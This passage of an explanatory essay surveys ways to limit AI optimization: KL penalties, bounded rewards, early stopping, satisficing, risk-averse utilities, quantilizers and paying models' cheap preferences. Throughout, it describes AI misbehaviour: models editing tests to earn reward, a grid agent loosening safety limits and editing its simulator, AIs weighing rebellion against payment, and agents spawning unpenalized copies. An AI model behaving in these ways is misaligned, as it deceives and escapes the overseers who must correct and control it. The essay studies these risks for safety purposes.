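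The penalty also applies only during training. If the policy has learned to pursue profit in some situations, the penalty may have made it do so less often, but doesn't limit how much profit the policy pursues when it does.

### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward always gives the penalized objective a finite total. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, then at the optimum no response is more than e^5 (about 148) times as likely as in the reference copy.

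Even with a bounded reward, training can push for more indefinitely if the reward keeps rising towards its bound. For example, a developer could replace a profit of w dollars with 1 − e^(−w/100), which never exceeds 1. Suppose seven attempts earn $1,000 and an eighth earns $1,001. Their rewards differ by less than one part in a million, but the eighth attempt still gets an advantage of +2.65 when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. A hard cap at $100 would stop training on that task, but the agent would learn nothing about running a shop that could earn $200.

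A cap on reward doesn't restrict how an agent earns it. For example, the reward for passing a test suite is at most 1, but models have still edited the tests to get it.

### Stopping training early

A developer can also end training before the model reaches the best score. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop if the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares on a side, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agent got better at the proxy.

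The paper explains this geometrically. If we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, every possible policy is a point inside a shape with flat sides, and every reward is a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a side, then slides it along that side. This can keep raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is below 90°. Under the resulting rule, training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate. For θ = 30°, the threshold is half the initial rate.

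This rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because it guards against every true reward that the angle allows. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, and estimating the angle requires some information about the true reward.

*EvalStop* (2026) instead stops a training run when scores on separate evaluations show that the reward has become misleading. In simulations that mixed healthy runs with reward-hacking ones, 98% of the runs it flagged were reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. A method that checked whether the training loss had levelled off missed far more of the reward-hacking runs. EvalStop has not yet been tested on real training runs, and its reliability is limited by the quality of the evaluations it uses.

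Early stopping leaves the objective unmet on purpose, but a shortfall in training doesn't by itself leave a model dissatisfied.

### Thresholds and target ranges

Setting a threshold can tell a deployed agent when its task is done, which limits on training don't do. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of the best one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard rule in which the agent tries options until one has an average reward above the chosen level, then stops searching and stays with it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that the target is a range of acceptable outcomes, and that reaching it changes what the agent does. One type of agent it describes tries unfamiliar options while nothing meets the target and becomes cautious once something does.

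The agent also needs to know how sure it must be. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) uses δ for the doubt an agent will accept. If δ is above zero, the agent settles on acceptable options after a finite time, but if δ is zero, it never stops exploring. Suppose a shop agent wants a supplier whose boxes earn at least $5 each on average, and one supplier's boxes really average $5.20, with a standard deviation of $1. The agent would typically need about 68 boxes to be 95% sure that this supplier is good enough and about 240 to be 99.9% sure, and it could never be completely sure.

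A threshold sets a minimum but doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. An agent told to earn at least $1,000 could accept a plan that earns $1 million by dangerous means. A target range also penalizes overshooting. An agent scored by −(x − 100)², where x is the number of boxes in stock, has a reason to stop ordering at 100. The language models in BioBlue sometimes overshot such targets anyway, so stating a range in the instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

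### Diminishing returns

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before. Its example of such a preference is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The utility never exceeds 1, so even control of the universe is worth no more than that. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised if it cooperates. It prefers cooperation if 0.51 × u(payment) is more than 0.50, which a payment of $394 achieves. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand most of the universe.

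The offer fails if the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. If it puts those chances at 99.9% and 99%, no payment is large enough. Raising the risk aversion in the formula from 0.01 to 1 causes another problem. The AI would then rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394.

Forethought suggests training a model on gambles below $1,000 and testing it on gambles up to $100,000. In initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. But these experiments only involved questions put to a model, and nobody can safely train or test an AI on a real chance to take over.

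Diminishing returns alone don't provide a stopping point, because another dollar always adds some utility. An agent with $1,000 still gains about 0.00003 in utility from another $100. If the effort of earning each $100 lowers its utility by 0.001, the agent stops at about $650, but if effort doesn't lower its utility, it never stops.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among good actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

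Removing the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if the utility function is badly wrong. With q = 0.01, a disastrous action that had a one in a million chance of being chosen now has a chance of at most one in 10,000. A maximizer would take that action every time if it ranked highest. But if the trusted distribution leads to disaster one time in 50, the upper limit on the chance of disaster is 200%, which provides no guarantee.

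Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 100. A program that samples from a base model and keeps the best answer is therefore similar to a quantilizer with the base model as its trusted distribution.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. A person choosing each step independently would complete the plan with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each step is in the top 1% by utility, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time completes the plan every time. Ranking whole plans would again make the harmful plan at most 100 times as likely as it is for a person, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

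*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's answer to the worry that a quantilizer would build a maximizer is that doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. This was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, because a distribution based on human behaviour would now include handing the job to a powerful AI agent. Forethought called training a quantilizer "an open problem" in a reply to a reader of its newsletter.

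### The certainty objection

Even a goal with a clear end can leave an agent with something to gain by continuing. Suppose an agent values a red car at 1 and any other result at 0. If it is 99.9% sure of success and another coat of paint would make that 99.95%, painting again adds 0.0005 to its expected utility. If effort doesn't reduce its utility, it paints again. Halving the remaining doubt a second time adds 0.00025, and each further halving adds less but never zero.

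A penalty for each coat gives the agent a stopping point. If the penalty is 0.0001 and each coat halves the remaining doubt, the first three coats raise the agent's confidence by 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125. The fourth would add only 0.0000625, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops at 99.9875%. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a similar limit on search. A decision-maker who samples options at random would need infinitely many draws to be certain of finding the best one, so in practice the search ends when resources run out.

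The penalty has to cover everything the agent causes. An agent penalized only for its own effort could rent a server and run a copy of itself without that penalty. The copy would then paint and guard the car without stopping. To prevent this, the agent's objective must also penalize the copy's work and side effects, or include other goals that the copy's activity would damage.

A time limit removes some of the incentive to keep acting. If the goal is for a car to be red at noon tomorrow, nothing the agent does after noon can make success more likely. The agent may still keep checking whether it succeeded, so the goal should not reward certainty for its own sake. The time limit also doesn't restrict what the agent does before noon.

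Another approach is to build agents that don't maximize. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success has no reason to prefer one with a 99.95% chance. The research programme *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* develops designs without a utility function. Such an agent still needs safety criteria for choosing among acceptable plans, since one of them may be to build a maximizer.

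### Is one unsatisfied preference enough?

*Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the certainty objection to argue that an AI will stay unsatisfied if even one of its preferences can never be fully met. Such an AI would prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources to satisfy that preference. The preference could also be to protect something forever, perhaps against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. More complicated goals make such a preference more likely.

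An agent that maximizes will keep seeking greater certainty that it has met its objective if acting has no downside, but it may not if acting does. Suppose an agent values following its instructions at 1 and could gain at most 0.0005 from greater certainty. Disobeying to gain that certainty is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the larger value is less than 1 in 2,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI might not value what stands in its way. Many people like chimpanzees, but people still destroy chimpanzee habitat for land and wood. The supplement adds that an AI with a finite goal could still need a whole solar system, or destroy humanity as a side effect of getting started. A stopping point therefore protects people only if it is set at a harmless level and the agent reaches it by harmless means.

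*Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that companies probably wouldn't want agents that do only enough, since users want their requests done well. But companies also have commercial reasons to make models do less, as length penalties show. These penalties teach models to use less computation, which is different from pursuing a goal in moderation.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

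Redwood Research suggested in 2026 that if training leaves a model with unintended preferences, developers could satisfy those that take few resources to satisfy. For example, if a model has a preference for high scores, developers could give it one for every task in which they don't catch it undermining their control.

To find out how much to give, developers would take a typical task and offer the model a choice:

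- a guaranteed outcome S, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment

They would adjust S until the model was roughly indifferent, and repeat this for other kinds of task. If the model values its favourite cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral one at 0, S is worth about 0.99. A model with only cheap preferences would then gain from subverting its developers only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that they would pay. If it were 90% confident, its chance of success would have to exceed about 89%.

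This calibration assumes that the model has a favourite among the outcomes developers can easily provide. A model that always preferred a higher number would have no such favourite, since developers could always add another digit. The proposal therefore suits a preference for full marks better than an open-ended preference for higher scores.

The proposal's author tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6 through a chat interface, giving it a draft of the proposal to read and a question about the Stamp Act to answer. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. It denied having preferences of this kind, but a summary of its reasoning suggests that it may have thought such preferences were unwelcome. Its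 choice of the donation reveals little, because the author had mistakenly made the donation at least as good as the gamble in that trial. The two trials also don't amount to a calibration, since S was never adjusted.

Redwood Research gives several reasons why the method could fail. A model may not believe that its developers will pay, or may be overconfident that it can take control. It may also hide ambitious goals. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, then once the first part is satisfied, the wish for power will drive its behavior, although the model would still have its payment to lose. A satisfied model might also work less hard, for example by giving up after its code fails a tenth test. Training it to work harder could make it care less about the payment. Redwood Research doesn't claim that the method would work for AIs vastly more powerful than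 humanity.

### An unknown breaking point

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need to limit optimization because they can't predict when it will become harmful. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, since models are finite, data are incomplete and training ends early. The objective is also a proxy for what the developers want. With enough optimization pressure, the difference between the proxy and the real goal could dominate, and capable agents might then resist correction. They recommend stopping training early or limiting model size.

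Falling short of a training objective doesn't establish much by itself, since a model that predicts 69.9% for the 70% coin has missed its target harmlessly. The argument depends on how often very large errors occur. Optimization stays useful if extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors, but it can become useless or harmful if the errors have the heavier tail. Being unable to measure that tail doesn't show that it is heavy. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" rather than a proven one.

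Selecting for high scores won't lower average quality if the errors are independent of real quality, even if they have a heavy tail. It lowers average quality only if high scores tend to come with bad results, as when an agent gets full marks by disabling a test. This does happen in reward hacking, so the concern is reasonable, but how common it is depends on the task.

If nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers can't tell whether a proposed limit comes before it. They can watch separate evaluations and stop when results get worse, as EvalStop does, but this doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible.

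### A theorem about catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more precise result about objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then edits the simulator that tests its code. Random behaviour would be much safer, because an agent needs skill to cause a large blackout this way.

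The theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × KL(v‖s)

where a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, v is how often the designer wants a safe result and s is the share of outcomes that are safe. The divergence compares two coins with probabilities v and s, measured in bits. The factor 1/a appears because the agent may be unable to reach the first safe outcome on its list and needs alternatives.

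Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can reach any given outcome one time in a million, and the designer wants safety half the time. The divergence is about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is about the length of a novel, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real numbers are far larger, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and a designer might need to provide for millions or billions of them. The practical conclusion depends on those estimates as much as on the proof.

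The proof also makes strong assumptions:

- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.
- Good outcomes are no easier to reach than bad ones.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the exact maximum.

The first assumption is the least realistic, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to have equal value, and replaces *a* with the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues expect that chance to remain tiny. But if "the grid runs much as it does today" counts as one group and an agent can almost always bring it about, 1/*a* falls to about 1 and the requirement nearly disappears.

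In both theorems, the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and the proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, so neither requires an unreachable objective. The agent causes a catastrophe by doing as well as possible on a flawed objective, and capping the reward would not prevent that.

A third theorem supports limiting the agent instead, using the KL penalty with a baseline of policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. Some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than that baseline, however little information the designer can provide, as long as some of the baseline's policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right strength. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it acts, which removes the assumption of a fixed objective.

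Marklund and colleagues' results apply to an agent that maximizes its objective while it acts. They do not establish when a model with frozen weights is safe.
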